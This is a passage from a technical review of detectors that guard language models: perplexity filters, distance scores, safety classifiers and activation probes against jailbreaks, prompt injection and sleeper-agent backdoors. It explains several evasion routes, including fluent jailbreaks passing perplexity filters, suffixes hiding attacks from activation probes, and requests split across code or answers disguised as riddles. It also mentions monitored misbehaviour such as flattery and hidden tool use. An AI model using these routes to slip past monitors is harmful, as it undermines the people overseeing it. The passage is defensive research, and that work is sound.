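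Even so, Mahalanobis distance beat likelihood in all three of the paper's main comparisons. Its average AUROC was 0.92 for the wrong language (such as Catalan given to a Spanish translator), 0.78 for a new domain and 0.84 for a new kind of dialogue. Likelihood scored 0.78, 0.73 and 0.65. One of the paper's own methods, which measures the Rényi divergence between the model's entire next-token distribution and a uniform one, scored 0.95, 0.85 and 0.79. A score that uses only the probability of the chosen token therefore misses useful information in the output probabilities.

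The signal that better detected unfamiliar text was not always better at filtering out poor translations. The researchers set thresholds to discard about a fifth of familiar text and applied them to text from new domains, such as medicine. Mahalanobis distance discarded 63% of the unfamiliar text, but the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, did not improve, going from 43.3 to 43.1. Likelihood discarded only 24% but raised the average to 47.5.

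### Repeating the comparison

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated much of Ren and colleagues' experiment in *AP-OOD*. Perplexity again performed below chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.417. Legal text was again hard to recognize, although their best result was somewhat higher, at 0.650.

Distance outperformed perplexity on summaries but not on translations, where their average AUROCs were nearly equal (0.715 and 0.723). Hofmann and colleagues suggest that a source sentence has few correct translations, so high perplexity is a clearer warning in translation than in summarization, where many different outputs are acceptable.

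This explains why results might differ between the two tasks, but not why they differ between the two studies. On computing texts, the perplexity of the translation had an AUROC of 0.343 in the original study and 0.913 in the new one. Both teams trained models of the same basic design on the same English–French data set, though with different training settings. Mahalanobis distance also varied, with an AUROC of 0.944 in the original study and 0.627 in the new one on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A good result for either score on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work well on another.

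Hofmann and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of Mahalanobis distance to averaging. If a normal text has tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an anomalous text has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both average to (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can distinguish them. Their own method learns how much weight to give each token, using only normal text. It reached 0.935 on the same summaries and 0.975 on the articles themselves.

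Embedding distance can also fail on tasks where very different problems have the same answer, because the output embeddings then contain little information about the problem. For example, 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 are both 4. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on simple arithmetic problems and tested it on more advanced mathematics. Perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.749 for the distance of the output embeddings. A score based on how much the Mahalanobis distance changed from layer to layer reached 0.988.

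### Distance scores on more recent models

Unfamiliar text is harder to define for a general-purpose language model, because its training data cover so much. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a rough measure of unfamiliarity. For the open model OLMo, a statement's perplexity closely tracked how often its word sequences appeared in the training data.

Distance scores can rank inputs backward on recent models too. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested a score on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from 2025. The score measured an input's distance from normal examples, using nine features that describe how activations change across layers. Its AUROC on hate speech was 0.444, which is worse than chance. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples of toxic text and hate speech reached 0.644 with the same features, so they did contain useful information.

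The center of the hateful texts was farther from the normal examples, but the hateful texts were also more tightly clustered. A group's average squared distance from a reference point is the squared distance of its center from that point plus the group's spread. For example, if normal texts are centered on the reference point with a spread of 9, their average is 9. If anomalous texts have a center 1 unit away and a spread of 4, their average is only 5, so they look more normal. The same reversal occurred with ironic tweets but not with spam, and most of Saghir's other tests gave correct rankings or inconclusive results.

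Some of the apparent successes were due to differences in text length. One distance score had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared spam only with normal messages of similar length.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) made the most relevant recent comparison for monitoring AI systems, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, on data that left out several kinds of misbehavior. They then tested whether adding perplexity or Mahalanobis distance to the guard's score helped catch those kinds. Each combination used a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table shows the share of conversations flagged with Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024.

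| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Extreme flattery of the user | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven kinds of misbehavior | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% |

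Using both scores together raised the average to 45.7%. In a similar test with Qwen2.5 models, the best combination with a 1.5-billion-parameter guard did at least as well as a guard about 20 times larger used alone. However, every method missed most of the hidden tool use and insecure code.

Perplexity worked best when unusual wording ran through much of a conversation, as with flattery. When only a few tokens were unusual, averaging hid them. Mahalanobis distance helped most when a conversation's activations lay far from the line along which familiar safe and unsafe conversations varied. The same sensitivity caused its high false-positive rate on Swahili translations of safe conversations.

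Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's normal data reduced that rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, without reducing the average share of misbehavior it caught. An operator could correct other false alarms in the same way, but someone would first have to confirm that the flagged conversations were harmless.

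## Perplexity filters against jailbreak prompts

Some jailbreaks add an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens chosen by a computer program, to a request that the model would normally refuse. The suffix makes the model more likely to comply. Perplexity filters catch these suffixes easily because they usually look like gibberish, but the filters usually miss jailbreaks that people write by hand, which tend to read like ordinary prose.

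### Why machine-made suffixes are improbable

A search program that keeps whichever tokens work will almost certainly produce unreadable text unless its designers also reward readability, because readable strings are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary text averages 3 nats per token, only about e^(3×20), or 10²⁶, of them are typical passages.

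The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the suffix's surprisal. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from this vocabulary have an average surprisal of at least ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats under any language model. Suffix tokens aren't truly random, but their average surprisal is much closer to 10.8 nats than to 3.

### False alarms on ordinary prompts

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 attack prompts with a program that Zou and colleagues had published that year, and calculated each prompt's perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% of the prompts scored above 1,000, and every genuine attack scored above 200. The other prompts ended in twenty exclamation marks, a placeholder that the program had not replaced, and scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas ignored these prompts because they had not worked as attacks.

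The study compared the attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Prompts in proper English generally had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A short prompt gives the model little context for predicting each word, and one rare word has a large effect on the average. For one-word messages such as "yes" and "continue", the calculation returned no number because there was no earlier token to predict from.

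No single threshold worked well on this mixture. Alon and Kamfonas measured performance with the F2 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, giving more weight to the detection rate. The best threshold, a perplexity of about 1,000, scored 87.2%. A small classifier trained on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens scored 94.2%. Length helps because an attack prompt must contain both a request and a suffix, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity are only a few tokens long.

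The classifier removed most of the false alarms, but it learned to do so from labeled attacks made by one program. That makes it a targeted detector, even though one of its two inputs is a surprise score. On new prompts, it missed only 4 of 359 machine-made attacks but all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

### Dilution and windows

Perplexity depends on the average surprisal, so ordinary text around a suffix can hide it. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens that average 3 nats and a 20-token suffix that averages 10. The average for the whole prompt is

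(80 × 3 + 20 × 10) / 100 = 4.4 nats

which gives a perplexity of e^4.4 ≈ 81, far below a threshold of 1,000. The suffix alone has a perplexity of e^10 ≈ 22,000. If there were only 10 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the prompt's perplexity would be about 2,100 and the filter would flag it.

A windowed filter avoids this by splitting the prompt into short stretches and flagging it if any stretch has high perplexity. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) compared a plain filter with one that used 10-token windows. Each filter's threshold was the highest value it measured on a set of openly harmful requests without suffixes, so both filters let all of those requests through by design. The windowed filter caught every suffix attack on five chat models, and the plain filter missed only 1% of the attacks on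 one of them.

When Jain and colleagues tuned attacks to have low perplexity, nearly all of them passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The tuning also weakened the attacks so much that they succeeded about as often as harmful requests with no suffix. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search programs of 2023 could not find suffixes that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the model, but they warned that this might change quickly.

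Both filters had high false-positive rates. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the plain filter flagged an average of 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, with the windowed figure ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Windows can add false alarms because one unusual window is enough to flag a prompt, and a long prompt has many windows. If each window independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt with two windows has a 1% chance of a false alarm and one with twenty has a 9.5% chance. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting one ordinary prompt in ten unacceptable, but thought the filter could be useful for choosing which prompts to send to other defenses.

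### Marking the suspicious span

A fixed window may cover only part of a suffix, or include ordinary text on either side. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, instead label every token as normal (cᵢ = 0) or suspicious (cᵢ = 1). They choose the labels that minimize

Σ [(1 − cᵢ)·sᵢ + cᵢ·u] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

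Here sᵢ is the token's surprisal under a language model, and u is its surprisal if it were picked at random from all printable tokens. Labeling a token normal adds a penalty of sᵢ, and labeling it suspicious adds a penalty of u. The λ term adds a further penalty each time the label changes, which favors long unbroken spans, and μ lowers or raises the penalty for suspicious labels.

For example, let u = 8 nats, λ = 5 and μ = 0. Marking a 20-token suffix that averages 10 nats per token lowers the token loss by 40 nats but adds a penalty of 5 for the one label change where it begins, so the method marks it. A rare 12-nat word in the middle of a normal sentence stays unmarked, because marking it would lower the token loss by only 4 nats and add a penalty of 10 for two label changes. Likewise, a common 4-nat word inside the suffix stays marked.

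A second version of the method gives the probability that a prompt contains no suffix. This probability was 0.99997 for a prompt asking for a plan to steal from a charity. Adding a suffix lowered it to about 10⁻²⁷.

Hu and colleagues tested 107 prompts with suffixes and 107 without. Both versions of their detector classified every prompt correctly, whether the surprisal came from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, or from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both also located the suffixes accurately. With the smallest GPT-2, the token-level F1 score, which balances missed tokens against wrongly marked ones, was 0.94 in one set of results and 0.98 in another.

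However, this test was easy. The attacks came from the same program that Alon and Kamfonas used, and the prompts without suffixes were plain English requests from the same source. The test included none of the code, foreign languages or one-word messages that had caused false alarms for Alon and Kamfonas.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, made the test much harder. They collected 1,012 suffix attacks from five families, some of them designed to produce readable text, and chose 1,012 ordinary prompts with a similar range of perplexities. Their own detector uses entropy, the average surprisal that the model expects from the next token before it sees it. The detector measures how far the entropy at each token is above its usual level in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model.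 It then keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

where Zₜ is the standardized difference at token t. The detector flags the prompt if W exceeds a threshold.

The running total, W, can detect a small shift if it lasts. If the differences in an ordinary prompt alternate between +1 and −1, W never exceeds 1. In a suffix where every difference is +0.5, no token stands out, but W reaches 10 after 20 tokens. The table shows AUROCs for six models.

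| Model | Perplexity of whole prompt | Best windowed perplexity | Running total of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The first column is at chance because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the ordinary prompts to produce this result. The other columns are more informative because they show that a suffix can leave a local trace even when the whole prompt has ordinary perplexity. The best window length varied from 1 to 15 tokens across models, and finding it required examples of attacks.

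Entropy turned out not to be the main reason for the improvement. On Llama 2 7B, a running total of plain surprisal reached an AUROC of 0.918, higher than the 0.878 for entropy. Thresholds on single tokens reached only 0.783 with surprisal and 0.706 with entropy. The way a detector combines surprisal across tokens can therefore matter more than replacing surprisal with another signal. (Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.)

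The detector still raised many false alarms. On Llama 2 7B, at the threshold with the best F1 score, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and on those it responded only inside the suffix. The rest were ordinary prompts. Since half the test set consisted of attacks, this implies it flagged roughly a fifth of the ordinary prompts.

### Unlikely text and harmful text

All these methods detect unusual wording, which is a side effect of how someone produced the attack. The request to steal from a charity is harmful with or without a suffix, but Hu and colleagues' method correctly did not flag its wording as unusual. A fluent jailbreak is also worded normally, so it has ordinary perplexity and passes the filter.

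Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested several defenses with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the trials reused the same prompts many times and the researchers defined this kind of jailbreak partly by its ordinary perplexity. But the result does show that such prompts are easy to find in public.

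*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that, in tests of 28 kinds of handwritten jailbreak, a perplexity filter tended to rate ordinary prompts as more suspicious than the attacks, because the ordinary prompts had relatively high perplexity. Reversing the score would make the filter miss gibberish attacks.

Google found a similar split when it tested defenses for its Gemini models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against attacks that produced readable text.

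Some automated attacks also fail to raise perplexity reliably. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that one such attack raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples and maximum perplexity in only 2. Perplexity varied so much between examples that any threshold would have produced many errors. The paper concluded that a perplexity filter might help alongside other defenses but was not practical on its own.

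A better language model wouldn't fix this, since it would only estimate more accurately how likely people are to write a given prompt.

### Surprise in the model's answer

A fluent jailbreak might still lead to an unusual answer. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, propose SENTRY, a detector that scores the first ten tokens of the model's response instead of the prompt. They expected a safety-trained model to be confident when it answers a harmless question or refuses a harmful one, and less confident when a jailbreak gets it to answer against its training.

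The score is a weighted average of the surprisal of the ten tokens:

score = Σ wᵢ · (−ln pᵢ)

The weights wᵢ sum to 1. A token gets more weight if deleting it would change the meaning of its sentence more, so uncertainty about a key noun counts for more than uncertainty about "the". Although Rubenbauer and colleagues call this measure entropy, it uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model produced.

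Each model received 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly harmful ones and 50 jailbreaks. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores for four of the eight models.

| Model | Harmless | Openly harmful | Jailbreak | Jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
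| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

The signal was clear on Llama 3 and Mistral but absent on Vicuna. Vicuna had weak safety training and answered 86% of the openly harmful requests, so answering a jailbreak was not unusual for it. Because Falcon3 refused every jailbreak, its results can't show whether the score would detect a successful one.

Rubenbauer and colleagues also compared SENTRY with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that Meta trained to recognize harmful content. SENTRY had a higher F1 score on Llama 3 (0.84 against 0.63) but a much lower one on Vicuna (0.45 against 0.88). The comparison favors SENTRY because Llama Guard was also limited to the first ten tokens of each response, which may not contain anything harmful yet. The researchers note that Llama Guard needs considerably more text to work.

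The threshold is also a problem because it flags about a quarter of harmless prompts by design. Rubenbauer and colleagues set it at the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, which requires no examples of attacks. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more jailbreaks. The main test included only 50 harmless prompts, too few to show how many jailbreaks the detector would still catch at a false-positive rate of, say, 0.1%.

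### How many flags are attacks

False positives matter more when attacks are rare. According to Alon and Kamfonas, Jain and colleagues' filter detected 80% of attacks tuned against it and flagged about 7% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts include 100 attacks, and a filter with those rates flags 80 of them. It also flags about 70,000 of the 999,900 ordinary prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in 900 is an attack.

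The odds show why. A flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after a flag = odds before × (0.80 / 0.07) ≈ odds before × 11

An elevenfold increase is substantial, but from 1 in 10,000 it means only about 1 flag in 900 is an attack. Catching every attack would raise that share only to about 1 in 700. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 80% of attacks would raise it to about 7 in 100. SENTRY's threshold would lower it to about 1 in 2,500 if it flags a quarter of ordinary prompts, even if it misses no attacks.

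These figures depend heavily on how common attacks are. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated a service where 4.2% of prompts were attacks. At that rate, about one in three prompts flagged by a filter that catches 80% of attacks and flags 7% of harmless prompts would be an attack. They used their detector as a gate, sending only the prompts it flagged to Llama Guard, which took about half a second per prompt. The gate avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 34% to the second, without lowering the F1 score of either. The best windowed perplexity gates avoided only 18% and 14%.

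The main risk with a gate is that it will miss an attack, which the second detector then never sees. All the attacks in the simulation had machine-made suffixes, so it doesn't show how many handwritten jailbreaks would have passed the gate unchecked. An operator could run the harm classifier on every prompt and use the surprise score only to raise additional flags, but this wouldn't save any classifier calls and would add the surprise score's false alarms to the classifier's.

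## Classifiers and activation probes trained on known misuse

Perplexity filters miss fluent jailbreaks because a harmful request can have ordinary wording. The alternative is to train a detector on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. Anthropic and Google have built such detectors for their own models. Some are language models trained to classify text, and others are activation probes, which need far less compute to run. These detectors work well on the kinds of misuse in their training data. Their performance is less certain on new kinds of misuse, where a generic detector has the best chance of competing.

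### How a linear probe works

A linear probe converts an activation vector x into a probability that the text is harmful:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For example, if w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (2, 1) has a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and a probability of 0.88. The activation (0, 1) has a score of −2 and a probability of 0.12.

Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log p(correct label), which is also a surprisal, but of the label given the activations rather than of the text.

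Each label applies to a whole exchange, but in a live conversation the probe has to classify the exchange while the model is still writing. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe's estimated probability of harm toward 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

Anthropic's researchers describe a solution in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score zₜ at each position, then weight that position's loss Lₜ by aₜ:

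loss = Σ aₜ·Lₜ, where aₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

With τ = 1, a position that scores 4 gets about 3,000 times as much weight as one that scores −4. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Smoothing prevents a single odd token from triggering a flag.

### From a written policy to a text classifier

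Real examples of people seeking help with chemical weapons are scarce, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated training data from a written policy. This "constitution" lists restricted topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each topic. The researchers created variations by translating and paraphrasing these examples and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, then added harmless conversations from contractors. They fine-tuned one language model on this data to check prompts and another to check answers token by token.

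About 183 people spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, despite a reward of up to $15,000. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons information, increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked 95% of a varied set of jailbreak attempts, while the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. These attempts used disguises that the researchers had left out of the training data, which is good evidence that the classifiers generalize to new jailbreaks on a known subject. But the people who attacked the prototype never attacked this version, so the two best results come from different systems.

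Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could split a request across harmless-looking pieces of code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with innocent ones, so that a classifier given only the answer could not interpret it. Such disguises also made the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

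Anthropic's first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute, so the researchers added a less compute-intensive classifier to screen exchanges first, and later used a linear probe for this step. In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a language model, and the system averages the probe's and the model's scores with nearly equal weights. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

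| Design | Relative compute cost | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the improvement in security is less clear. At the first design's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

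Anthropic's researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

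### Long prompts and rewritten attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind's researchers built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts to Gemini can contain around a million tokens, and training on activations from such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers therefore wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

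Their training data included attack requests labeled by security experts and ordinary traffic. It also included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. They set each threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table shows error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

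| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
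| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The first probe failed on long prompts because averaging over all tokens diluted the attack signal, as it does in a perplexity filter. Taking the highest score in any short stretch of tokens recovers the signal but causes false alarms, as it does in a windowed filter. The second probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

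The selected probe takes a weighted average within each ten-token window, giving more weight to tokens it learned were informative, and then uses the highest of these averages. This solved most of the length problem without training on long prompts. It helped much less with attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and the probe missed 42.5% of those. Fixing the length problem therefore doesn't make a probe robust to attacks disguised in new ways.

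The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted language models. The method with the lowest overall error used the probe alone when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% or so of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the uncertainty in this comparison was large. Google has since deployed misuse probes based on this work in Gemini.

### What the probe has learned

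A probe can get excellent test results by learning differences in style instead of harm if its harmful and harmless examples come from different collections. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. The same probe separated two collections of *harmless* prompts with an AUROC of 0.792. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but none of 300 attacks designed to evade the defenses.

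Matched examples reveal the problem and can help fix it. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), probes on six models had a median AUROC of 0.99 in a standard test. This fell to 0.87 when the researchers compared each attacked conversation with a matched clean version. Adding such pairs to the training data raised it to 0.98, at least for applications already covered in training.

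Ordinary cross-validation can hide this weakness because every data set contributes to both the training and test data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers trained probes on 28 data sets and tested them on a 29th, repeating this for every set. The standard deviation of accuracy across the held-out sets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with about 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, so the result depended mostly on which data set the researchers left out.

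Some probes do transfer well. In *BASIS* (2026), probes trained on any one of six types of prompt injection recognized the other five, with perfect AUROC on Qwen3-8B. But these were standard attacks that no one had adapted to evade the probe, and the six types may be similar enough that a probe trained on one can detect the rest.

Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents" shows even more striking transfer. Its researchers trained models with backdoors that made them write vulnerable code or insult the user when a trigger appeared. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reports that linear detectors could predict this behavior with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers built each detector using only pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" in answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The pairs contained no information about the trigger or what the model would do.

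This may not be a general way to detect unforeseen faults with almost no labels, because whether a prompt would trigger the bad behavior was unusually prominent in these models' activations. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the models may have been too simple a test. Training a model to switch between two sharply different behaviors could itself create a strong internal signal, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one.

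### One-class detectors against trained probes

The argument for using only normal data is that nobody can list all future attacks. *Trust The Typical* (2026) proposes learning what safe use looks like and treating departures from it as unsafe. The proposal relies partly on the claim that jailbreaks are out-of-distribution by definition, since they must deviate from natural language. Handwritten jailbreaks with ordinary perplexity are strong evidence against this claim. They might still produce unusual activations, so the method is worth testing on activations.

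In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared several one-class detectors with a supervised linear probe on six models. They fitted the one-class detectors to activations from about 165,000 safe examples. The unsafe examples were hateful language, requests for harmful content, and attacks from eight jailbreak methods.

One of their own detectors first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few out of 16,384 features. It then groups the safe examples into clusters and keeps the k features that are active most often. The score of a new example is its distance from the center μ of the nearest cluster, counting only those features:

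score = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|

Noise from irrelevant directions is a weakness of Mahalanobis distance, and discarding the rare features should reduce that noise. The next table compares the supervised probe with the best one-class method in each case. "Caught" is the share of unsafe examples flagged at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Best one-class AUROC | Probe caught | Best one-class caught |
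|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.794 | 87.6% | 35.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96.4% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 90.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.942 | 95.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.925 | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 94.2% | 64.2% |

On Llama 3, the AUROCs differ by only 0.035, but the probe caught twice as many unsafe examples. The one-class figures also somewhat overstate practical performance, because the best method varied by model and an operator would need unsafe examples to choose one. On Qwen3 and GPT-oss, the best method by either measure was a mixture of Gaussians, which scores an activation by its negative log-likelihood, a measure of surprise.

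Chen and colleagues' cluster-distance detector raised many false alarms on new kinds of harmless text. They set a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples and applied it to two harmless collections unlike the safe training data. The detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new text, depending on the model. They then rescaled the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, or more than 3,000 unsafe examples and 500 harmless ones. This reduced the false-positive rate on the new text to 4.1% or less, and detection became about as good as the supervised probe's. But a detector that uses labeled unsafe examples is no longer one-class. Chen and colleagues say they don't recommend such detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

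Their probe had an advantage, however, because they trained it on the same categories of unsafe text that appeared in the test. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by training a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful prompts, then testing it on twelve jailbreak families absent from its training data. They compared the probe with windowed perplexity and several detectors that use a model's internals.

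One of these, MTK, falls between one-class and targeted detection. At each layer, it finds a prompt's nearest harmless examples and measures how many harmful examples are closer. It then flags any pattern across layers that is unusual for harmless prompts. So MTK needs harmful examples, but fits its final step only to normal data. The table shows the average share of attacks caught across the twelve families, with thresholds meant to flag 1% or 5% of real users' harmless prompts.

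| Model | Probe, 1% | MTK, 1% | Perplexity, 1% | Probe, 5% | MTK, 5% | Perplexity, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.3% | 12.5% | 17.1% | 70.5% | 57.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 68.3% | 74.2% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 50.6% | 60.8% | 21.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.8% | 36.9% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 55.4% | 12.1% |

The probe caught more than twice as many attacks as perplexity on every model, but it missed most attacks at the stricter 1% threshold. MTK beat the probe on three of the four models at the 5% threshold, but on only one at 1%. A detector that looks for unusual patterns can therefore sometimes beat an ordinary probe on new attacks, if it has harmful examples to define the patterns.

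The average also obscures surprise's clear advantage on SAA, a family of suffix-based attacks. At the 1% threshold, perplexity caught every SAA attack on three models and a quarter of them on Vicuna, while the probe caught none on any model. Excluding SAA would lower perplexity's average on Llama 2 from 17% to about 10% and raise the probe's to about 40%.

The suffix itself seems to hide these attacks from internal detectors. On Llama 2, at the 5% threshold, MTK caught 11% of 850 different harmful requests when they had the suffix and 94% when they didn't. So the same gibberish that helps an attack evade an activation-based detector can make it easy to catch with a perplexity filter. An operator who runs both would catch attacks that either alone would miss.

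Neither score's threshold carried over reliably to real prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a standard collection of written instructions, the probe flagged 12% to 20% of real users' harmless prompts and perplexity flagged 12% to 17%. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts corrected the excess false alarms but reduced the probe's detection rate on Llama 2 from 95% to 71%.

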